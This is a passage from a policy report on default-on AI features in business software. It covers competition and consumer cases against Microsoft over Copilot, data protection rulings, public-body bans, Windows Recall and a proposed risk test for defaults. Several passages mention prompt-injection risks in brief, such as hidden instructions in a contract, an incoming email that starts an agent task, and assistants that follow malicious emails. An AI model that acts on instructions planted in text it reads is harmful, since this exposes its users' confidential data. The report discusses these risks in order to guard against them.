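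The CMA hired Jigsaw Research to study how UK customers buy business software, what alternatives they have and whether they could switch, according to the CMA's *Microsoft's business software ecosystem* (2026). These questions are mostly about buying, but a company may have freely chosen Microsoft 365 without ever deciding whether to run Copilot. It would be worth asking customers about that too.

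If the CMA intervenes, the effect on defaults will depend on which rules it chooses. It has raised the possibility of rules on set-up, prompts, bundling and access for rivals, but has not proposed the specific versions below.

| Possible rule | What it could change | What it might leave unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| A neutral choice of assistants during set-up | The administrator picks a supplier before any assistant starts | The chosen assistant could still search every mailbox |
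| Clearer information and prompts | More administrators learn about a feature and its alternatives | An unconfigured setting could still mean "on" |
| A version of the suite without the assistant | Customers could buy the office programs alone | Existing customers might have to change plan to benefit |
| Equal access for rival assistants | Customers could replace Copilot more easily | Copilot could still start by default |

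Some of these rules would do more for competition than for security. Equal access, for instance, would let customers connect another company's assistant to their email, which may give them more choice but creates another route to confidential data. The CMA recognises that Microsoft's close integration of its products can improve security. It would have to preserve that benefit while opening the software to rivals, and administrators would still have to decide which rivals to trust.

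### Competition cases in the EU and the United States

Microsoft gave the European Commission legally binding commitments to offer Office 365 and Microsoft 365 without Teams at a suitably lower price. It also promised to make Teams work better with competing products and to let customers take their data elsewhere. Microsoft applied these commitments worldwide, although the UK's Competition and Markets Authority notes that nobody can legally enforce them in the UK.

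A similar remedy for Copilot would suit an organisation that wanted no assistant at all. It would be less useful to an organisation that wanted the chat tool but not its connection to company mailboxes, because a cheaper suite without Copilot would remove both. Separate controls for chat and company data would suit that organisation better.

The EU's Digital Markets Act places duties on very large technology companies, which it calls gatekeepers, including duties on default settings and user choice. Microsoft is a gatekeeper for Windows, so the Act is more relevant to an app that Microsoft installs on a PC than to a Copilot button inside Word. In 2024, Germany's competition authority decided that Microsoft was of "paramount significance for competition across markets", partly because of how Microsoft uses cloud services and AI across its products. The decision allows the authority to prohibit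 certain conduct.

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission has also investigated Microsoft. *Microsoft regulatory roundup 2025*, by the software licensing consultancy SAMexpert, describes the investigation as the agency's most comprehensive look at the company since the 1990s. The investigation produced no public developments between March and the end of 2025.

### Consumer cases over Copilot

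Consumer authorities in Australia, Italy and the UK have acted against Microsoft over Copilot. All three cases concern household subscriptions to Microsoft 365, so none of them would directly change the default in a company's tenant.

In the UK, Microsoft added Copilot to existing Personal and Family plans from January 2025, at no extra cost until the subscription ended. Slaughter and May's *CMA investigates Microsoft over marketing of subscription plans* explains that Microsoft then automatically renewed these customers on a more expensive plan with the new features unless they cancelled or chose another plan. For a limited time, existing customers could move to a "Classic" plan with the old features at the old price, which was £25 a year cheaper, according to BTW Media, a technology news site.

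The CMA opened a consumer protection investigation on 27 July 2026, separate from its competition case. According to its case page, *Microsoft* (2026), the CMA is examining whether Microsoft's messages before renewal were misleading and whether customers had clear information about their options and the difference in cost. It is still gathering evidence, has made no finding and expects to give an update by the end of the year.

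The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) had already taken Microsoft to court in October 2025. The ACCC alleged in *Microsoft in court for allegedly misleading millions of Australians over Microsoft 365* that the company had misled customers about the availability of the Classic plan, which subscribers would find only if they began to cancel. It asked for penalties, compensation for affected customers and court orders. In November, Microsoft apologised to Australian subscribers and offered refunds to those who switched to Classic.

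The Italian Competition Authority opened its own case in June 2026. It suspects that Microsoft explained the price increase piecemeal and did not make clear that the subscription now included Copilot and Designer, an AI image tool. It also objects that Microsoft appears to have put consumers on the more expensive plan by default unless they withdrew. Morningstar's *Microsoft Probed in Italy Over Pricing of AI Bundles* reports that Microsoft said it was committed to complying with Italian consumer law and would cooperate.

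Regulators in all three countries are concerned with how Microsoft told people about a price rise, not with what Copilot can do with their files. A clearer message before renewal might therefore have satisfied them even if Copilot had stayed on. The extra cost is small for each household, but if a million UK subscribers would have chosen Classic had they known about it, together they would have overpaid by £25 million a year.

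A ten-person company with a business plan generally cannot rely on consumer law, although it may be no better than a household at noticing a change in its subscription. Stronger UK rules on subscription contracts are not due until spring 2027, according to TLT's *CMA launch consumer protection investigation into Microsoft 365 subscriptions*, and they are also for consumers. But a supplier could voluntarily give business customers similar protection by telling every administrator, before a new default affects the bill, how much the old option costs and how to keep it. This would help in cases such as GitHub's change to the effort level of its code reviews.

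### Data protection authorities

Data protection authorities have more direct power over defaults in business software. Under the GDPR, they can order an organisation to change how it uses personal data or to stop using it. They can also fine an organisation that breaks the rule on data protection by default up to €10 million or 2% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. But that rule mainly binds the employer, so an authority that objected to an assistant being on by default might have to start with an employer that had never chosen it.

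In March 2024 the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, found that the European Commission had broken data protection rules in its use of Microsoft 365. The case was not about AI. One problem was that the Commission's contract did not specify clearly enough which personal data Microsoft would collect and for what purposes. The Supervisor ordered the Commission to fix this, and closed the case in July 2025 after the Commission and Microsoft had changed their arrangements.

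The Supervisor addressed its order to the Commission, as the customer, but Microsoft changed its terms as well. However, the Commission is a large and unusually influential customer. A small company ordered to justify its use of an assistant would probably just switch the assistant off, and Microsoft would have little reason to change the default for anyone else.

The European Data Protection Board's guidelines predate these assistants and leave it unclear whether an unconfigured setting can count as a customer's instruction. A clear ruling could affect far more organisations than a fine against one employer, because it would apply wherever a supplier treats an unconfigured setting as permission to use personal data in a new way.

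### Public bodies that switched AI off

A public body can turn off a feature on its own systems without waiting for a regulator or proving that the supplier broke the law. In March 2024 the US House of Representatives barred its staff from using Copilot because its cybersecurity office thought the tool might leak House data to cloud services the House had not approved. In September 2025 the House announced it would begin giving staff a version of Copilot with stronger legal and data protections.

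The European Parliament reportedly took a similar step in February 2026, when it disabled built-in AI features on the work devices of its members and staff. The concern was again that some features sent data to cloud services, and that the IT department could not guarantee the security of that data. The Parliament's decision is more relevant to defaults because it covered features that came with devices people already had.

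The House accepted Copilot on different terms from those it had refused, so its later decision does not mean that the ban was a mistake. As with SURF's advice to Dutch universities, the initial refusal allowed for a better arrangement later.

These bans are weaker evidence of how dangerous an assistant would be in an ordinary office. A parliament holds unusually sensitive material, and foreign governments have good reason to try to steal it. Its security staff will also get more blame for a leak than for banning a tool that could have saved colleagues time. A ban may also increase shadow AI, the use of AI tools without the organisation's approval.

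Public bodies could influence defaults more widely through what they buy. A government department with tens of thousands of licences could require in its contract that features with access to its data stay off until it agrees to them. That would protect the department straight away, but a local charity using the same software would benefit only if the supplier found it easier to change the default for everyone.

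### Whether the law explains regional defaults

Suppliers sometimes choose a more cautious default where the law is stricter, without a regulator bringing a case. Google's "smart features" use the content of people's emails, chats and meetings for purposes such as suggesting text. Google leaves them off by default in the European Economic Area (EEA), the UK, Switzerland and Japan. Microsoft installs the Copilot app automatically outside the EEA, including in the UK.

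The two lists probably reflect different laws. The Digital Markets Act is a more likely reason for Microsoft to leave out the EEA than data protection law, because it gives Microsoft specific duties as the maker of Windows and does not apply in the UK. The UK kept data protection rules very similar to the EU's after it left, so if those rules were the reason, Microsoft would probably have left out the UK as well. The Digital Markets Act cannot explain why Google's smart features are off in the UK and Japan. Privacy law is a better explanation, along with Japan's legal protection for the secrecy of communications.

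Customer complaints may also have led Microsoft to change a default. Windows Latest's *Microsoft says it won’t auto-install Microsoft 365 Copilot app on Windows 11* (2026) reported that the company paused automatic installation of the Copilot app in March 2026. The site speculated that customers' anger was the likely reason. If so, the complaints delayed the app by only about three months, whereas the European exception lasted.

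A supplier may also be waiting until it is technically ready, or deciding how much risk to take. For example, Microsoft is changing its default for Claude in the EU as the models move inside its data boundary, which does not require a change in the GDPR. Microsoft is also bringing the same default to the UK, where neither a new location for the models nor an obvious change in the law explains it.

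The Teams commitments are better evidence that regulation changes what suppliers do, because Microsoft made them to settle a specific competition case. Microsoft also chose to apply them worldwide. It has not done the same with the Copilot app, so administrators in the UK have to opt out of an installation that does not happen by default in France.

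## Whether a default should be treated as a safety decision

A third position is that the default should depend on the risk. An agent that sends email can do much more damage than a tool that rewrites a paragraph, so a single rule will be too strict for the tool or too lax for the agent. On this view, low-risk features can start switched on, but deciding whether to switch on a riskier one by default is a safety decision, and the supplier should take as much care over it as over a change to who can open a file.

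### What a safety decision requires

A supplier can call any choice a safety decision, so the term needs a definition that outsiders can check. Six requirements seem reasonable:

1. A named person with the power to stop the release approves the default and answers for it.
2. The supplier writes down what could go wrong, who would suffer, and why "on" is still better than "off".
3. It tests the feature with the settings that a customer who does nothing will have.
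4. It releases the feature to a small group first and decides beforehand what would make it stop.
5. It can withdraw the feature quickly, and customers can switch it off and delete the data it created.
6. It publishes its reason for the default, including the risks it considered.

Suppliers could easily neglect the third. For ServiceNow, it would have meant testing its agents together in their default groups, with the permissions and data a real customer would have.

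A vendor's published reason for a default has to cover risk as well as convenience. GitHub's statement that immediate access to models "reduces friction" explains why customers might like a default but doesn't address whether it is safe.

A supplier could meet all six requirements and still switch the feature on. Customers would at least know that somebody had considered the alternative.

### The argument from exposure

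The case for treating a default as a safety decision is that defaults determine how many people a flaw can affect, that this number is part of the risk, and that suppliers choose defaults knowingly. On this view, a default needs the same scrutiny as other controls on risk.

The first premise is true of access but only partly true of use. If nobody records a choice, the supplier's default determines whether staff have the feature, but some of them will never open it. In the earlier example of a company with 10,000 seats, the default probably multiplied exposure by two to six, not counting any reduction in shadow AI.

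The second premise also holds, but it supports scrutiny in proportion to risk rather than equal scrutiny for everything. Suppose a formatting aid causes an average of €0.01 of harm per user each year, and an agent causes €5. Switching each on for another 100,000 people would add €1,000 of expected harm a year from the formatting aid and €500,000 from the agent, so only the agent justifies a long review. A full comparison would also count the benefits and the harm from whatever people would use instead.

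GitHub's record supports the third premise. In November 2025, GitHub treated an unconfigured enterprise policy as disabled, then wrote a different rule for 2026 with a list of exceptions. Digital Matters' *GitHub Copilot Default Enablement* (2026) reports that, before the October change, GitHub showed administrators a banner counting the eligible policies they had not configured. GitHub could therefore have known how many policies its default would set for each customer.

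However, a supplier can choose a default setting without knowing all its effects. ServiceNow intended each of its three defaults but may not have foreseen how an attacker could combine them. This weakens the claim that suppliers knowingly choose the consequences of their defaults, but it also gives them another reason to test those defaults.

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion follows only if scrutiny prevents more harm than the delay causes. Nobody seems to have measured this for workplace AI, so the argument has to be made feature by feature.

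### Features that suppliers already keep off

Microsoft, GitHub and OpenAI already grade some of their defaults by risk. Microsoft keeps Claude models that require data retention, such as Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, off everywhere, including in regions where it switches other Claude models on. Topedia Blog quotes Microsoft's explanation that Anthropic stores this data, which is "not subject to your Microsoft Customer Agreement". When Microsoft introduced Anthropic as a subprocessor, it also left Anthropic's models out of US government clouds because they lacked certification under FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for federal use. Microsoft explained that administrators there had no setting to turn the models on.

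GitHub's default never switches on preview models, models outside its data retention agreement, or open-weight models such as DeepSeek and Kimi, whose files anyone can download and run. When it began enforcing the policy, GitHub gave no reason for excluding open-weight models. Its default for features also excludes the setting that stores a programmer's local sessions in the cloud, according to Digital Matters.

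These exclusions mostly concern data terms and how finished a product is. GitHub pays less attention to what a feature can do, since the same default covers the policy on MCP servers. A customer who never chooses a setting therefore won't add an open-weight model, but can end up allowing connections to outside tools.

OpenAI does take account of what a feature can do when it sets defaults. In ChatGPT Enterprise, its product for large organisations, staff can build small web apps called Sites. The *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes* list public publishing of Sites as off by default, along with Sites' access to other apps that staff have connected. OpenAI also turns off by default a permission that lets an incoming Gmail message start a task automatically. This is sensible, because otherwise a stranger could start the task by sending an email.

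OpenAI switched on ChatGPT Work, an agent that can create documents, use connected apps and operate a browser, for Enterprise members unless an administrator turned it off. Some of the agent's riskier triggers and connections are off by default. This compromise is reasonable if administrators approved the connected apps with an agent in mind, but less so if they approved them for a chat tool.

OpenAI's treatment of new models is harder to explain. In late September, enterprise administrators had to enable the new GPT-6.1 Sol in Work and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A week later, GPT-6 reached the ordinary chat under an existing access setting, with no new preview period for administrators. There may be a good reason, such as the greater powers of Work and Codex, but OpenAI did not give one in the notes. Publishing the reason would help administrators predict how OpenAI will release the next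 model.

### Windows Recall

Recall is a Windows feature that regularly saves snapshots of a user's screen and lets the user search them in ordinary language. Unlike the cloud assistants discussed so far, it stores the snapshots on the PC, but it shows what a supplier can do when critics treat its default as a security problem.

Microsoft originally planned to turn Recall on by default on Copilot+ PCs, which are Windows computers built to run AI locally. Users would have had to opt out through checkboxes, according to SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Bows to Public Pressure, Disables Controversial Windows Recall by Default*. Security researchers then described several ways malware could steal the data Recall collected. The first version kept screenshots and activity logs in unencrypted files, according to Tech Newsday's *Microsoft’s Recall feature raises new security concerns despite overhaul*.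 The security researcher Kevin Beaumont wrote that "the work hasn't been done properly", as quoted in Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft Reconsiders Windows Recall* (2024).

In June 2024 Microsoft turned Recall off by default and said that to use the feature, people would have to enrol in Windows Hello, its system for signing in with a face, fingerprint or PIN. It still planned to offer a preview on all Copilot+ PCs from 18 June, but then announced in *Update on the Recall preview feature for Copilot+ PCs* that volunteers in its Windows Insider Program would test Recall first.

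That September, Microsoft's *Update on Recall security and privacy architecture* (2024) described a redesigned Recall that encrypted the snapshots, tied the keys to the user's identity and processed the data in an isolated part of memory. Microsoft's security team had spent months reviewing and attacking the design, an outside company had tested it, and Microsoft had assessed its impact on privacy, fairness and other risks. Users could delete snapshots or remove Recall entirely. After further delays, Microsoft began the wider rollout in April 2025, and ITPro's *Third time lucky?* reported that users had to opt in before Recall would save anything.

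Microsoft had by then met most of the six requirements, though it did not say in its September account who had approved the default. It did much of this only after outsiders objected. Researchers could examine Recall before its release because it ran on a PC. Customers of a cloud assistant are less likely to get such a warning. Organisations were already using Copilot when researchers found EchoLeak.

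Recall is now disabled and removed by default on work computers that an organisation manages. An administrator has to allow it, and each employee then has to opt in to saving snapshots. According to Microsoft's documentation, administrators cannot opt in for employees or view their snapshots. This default is much stricter than the one for Work IQ, Copilot's link to company data.

In April 2026 Microsoft (2026) began rolling out data loss prevention for Recall, which can keep labelled documents out of snapshots. Microsoft left this protection off by default as well, so administrators should write data loss prevention rules before allowing Recall.

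Tech Newsday reports that the researcher Alexander Hagenah still sees a weakness in how Recall handles data after the user signs in. Microsoft is testing a more limited alternative, Context Vault, according to TechRadar's *Literally never in my life wanted a tool like Recall*. Context Vault collects nothing by default, because people have to install it from the Microsoft Store and add content by hand.

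### Design, delay and routine approvals

An off default limits how many people are using a product when its security design fails. The weakness that Hagenah described, for example, can expose snapshots only on computers where somebody has turned Recall on. Security engineers might object that safe design matters more than settings. Recall's encryption protects people who use it, which an off default cannot do, and an assistant that reliably ignored strangers' instructions would be much safer to switch on. Suppliers should not use an off default as an excuse for a weak product. But prompt injection may never have a complete fix, so the default will probably matter for a long time.

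A second objection is that reviews delay safer models too. Suppose an organisation receives 1,000 malicious emails a month that reach its assistant. If the old model follows the instructions in 2% of them and the new one in 1%, each month of review results in ten more successful attacks, and the six requirements would have made the organisation less safe.

OpenAI's desktop app involves a similar trade-off. Since August, administrators have been able to turn off its automatic updates so they can review each release. OpenAI left them on by default and warns organisations that turn them off to install security fixes promptly themselves.

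This objection is right about upgrades. A supplier should compare a new model with the one it replaces. If the new model does better in security tests and keeps the same terms and permissions, the supplier should switch it on without waiting for customers to do so. It should publish the test results, because a newer model is not always harder to mislead. The objection is weaker when a new feature replaces nothing.

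Finally, administrators who have to approve everything may stop reading what they approve. OpenAI now lets administrators change the availability of up to 25 plugins (packages of instructions and connected apps) at once. This saves time, but it also makes it easier to approve plugins without reviewing each one.

Suppliers can avoid this by asking for fewer decisions. They can meet most of the six requirements without involving the customer, and need to ask an administrator only when the answer depends on the customer's own data or duties. If that applied to one in twenty of Microsoft's roughly 1,400 annual announcements, administrators would face about 70 decisions a year, or slightly more than one a week. That is a lot for a small company but manageable for an IT department.

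### A test for individual features

Five questions can help a supplier decide which features need an administrator's agreement. Can the customer undo any harm the feature causes, and not just switch it off? Does the feature read text that outsiders can write? Can it act on other systems? Does it handle data outside the terms the customer has already accepted, for example by sending it to another country or keeping it for longer? Could the customer detect any harm?

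A feature should stay off until an administrator agrees if any of these conditions applies:

- Data leaves the existing terms.
- The feature reads outsiders' text and can also act on other systems.
- It could cause harm that the customer could neither undo nor readily detect.

Otherwise it can start on, with proper notice.

| | Drafting aid | Company-wide search | New subprocessor | Agent with outside tools |
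|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can the customer undo the harm? | Usually, by correcting the draft | Not once someone has read a confidential file | Not for data already sent | Sometimes, but not for a sent email |
| Does it read outsiders' text? | Only what the user opens or pastes | Yes, if it covers email or shared files | Same as before | Usually |
| Can it act on other systems? | No | Not by design | Same as before | Yes |
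| Does data leave existing terms? | No | No | Depends on contract, location and retention | Often |
| Could the customer detect harm? | Usually, by reading the draft | Rarely, because the permissions worked | Only if logs identify the company | Only with detailed logs |
| Suggested default | On | Off until the customer has checked permissions | On only if terms stay the same and logs are adequate | Off, with approval for each tool |

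ChatGPT for Word resembles the drafting aid. It drafts from notes, summarises documents and revises selected text. OpenAI switched it on by default from 1 October, two weeks after announcing it. A contract from another company could contain hidden instructions, but if the tool can't send data anywhere, the likely result is a bad summary. Customers still have a reason to check the default, because using the tool in Word counts towards their paid usage.

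Company-wide search fails the test even if it only answers questions. If a colleague finds a salary spreadsheet, nobody can undo the disclosure, and the logs will show only that she read a file she had permission to open. The supplier could start by limiting search to a few sites whose permissions somebody has checked.

The new subprocessor is the hardest case. Bringing Anthropic under Microsoft's contract kept the main terms in place, but customers also need to know when Anthropic handled a request. Office 365 for IT Pros criticised the lack of audit detail when Microsoft first used Claude in Researcher, a Copilot agent. Under this test, Microsoft should not switch Claude on for an EU tenant on 9 December unless that tenant's processing has moved inside the EU Data Boundary. In the UK, where requests will go to the United States, Claude should stay off unless the customer has already accepted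 US processing. A law firm that has promised not to use new subprocessors would want Claude off in every case, so even a default that passes the test needs a long notice period.

Agents with outside tools can also weaken the promise that an assistant follows each user's permissions. OpenAI's shared tasks and its assistant for Slack and Microsoft Teams use workspace connections. These have the permissions of the connected account, not of the person asking, according to Digital Matters' *ChatGPT Enterprise Admin Checklist* (2026). A junior employee might therefore get an answer from files that only the connected account can open. No connection exists until an administrator creates one, as the test recommends. According to OpenAI, agent builders can also restrict the details that an agent may pass to an app. A company could perhaps use this to limit an email tool to the company's own addresses.

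GitHub should not permit connections to MCP servers by default. An administrator should decide first. A programmer normally still has to add the tool before a connection is made, but may not know what the company has promised its clients.

The test has two weaknesses. Suppliers would answer questions about their own products, which is a reason to publish the answers. A feature that passes today may also fail after an update, so the supplier has to repeat the test whenever a feature gains a new capability.

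### Whether safety frameworks and AI laws cover defaults

AI developers publish safety frameworks, including OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, but these deal mainly with much larger harms, such as help with biological weapons or major cyberattacks. The companies use them to decide what safeguards a powerful model needs, not whether an email program should have it switched on by default. An assistant that revealed everyone's salary would fall far below the frameworks' thresholds.

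California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish and follow a framework for catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A default could in principle contribute to such an incident. If an attack through a default-on agent cost 10,000 companies slightly more than $100,000 each, the total would pass $1 billion. But the law covers only certain kinds of incident, such as a model carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. Developers must also publish a report when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model, but switching on an existing model for more customers would not usually trigger this requirement.

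New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach from 1 January 2027 and will not generally cover product defaults either. California's law requires developers to follow their own published frameworks, so a developer could make a promise about defaults partly enforceable by including it in its framework, though probably only as far as the promise concerned catastrophic risk.

The *AI Risk Management Framework*, published by the US standards agency NIST in 2023, recommends that organisations decide whether to deploy AI systems, test them in conditions similar to real use and assign responsibility for deactivating them. These steps resemble several of the six requirements, but the framework is voluntary and makes no recommendation on whether any feature should be on or off by default.

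The "least functionality" control in NIST's catalogue of security controls, *SP 800-53*, requires an organisation to configure a system to provide only essential capabilities. Another control requires it to analyse the effects of changes before making them. US federal agencies have to apply controls from this catalogue to their systems, so an agency could have a duty to turn off a feature that its supplier had turned on, much as a European employer does under the GDPR.

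ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, requires organisations to assess the effects of their AI systems and to plan changes to how they manage those systems. A company can be certified as meeting the standard, but the certificate is evidence that it has a process, not that a particular default is safe. Customers should therefore ask whether the process covers changes to defaults, and request the assessment for any change that affects them.
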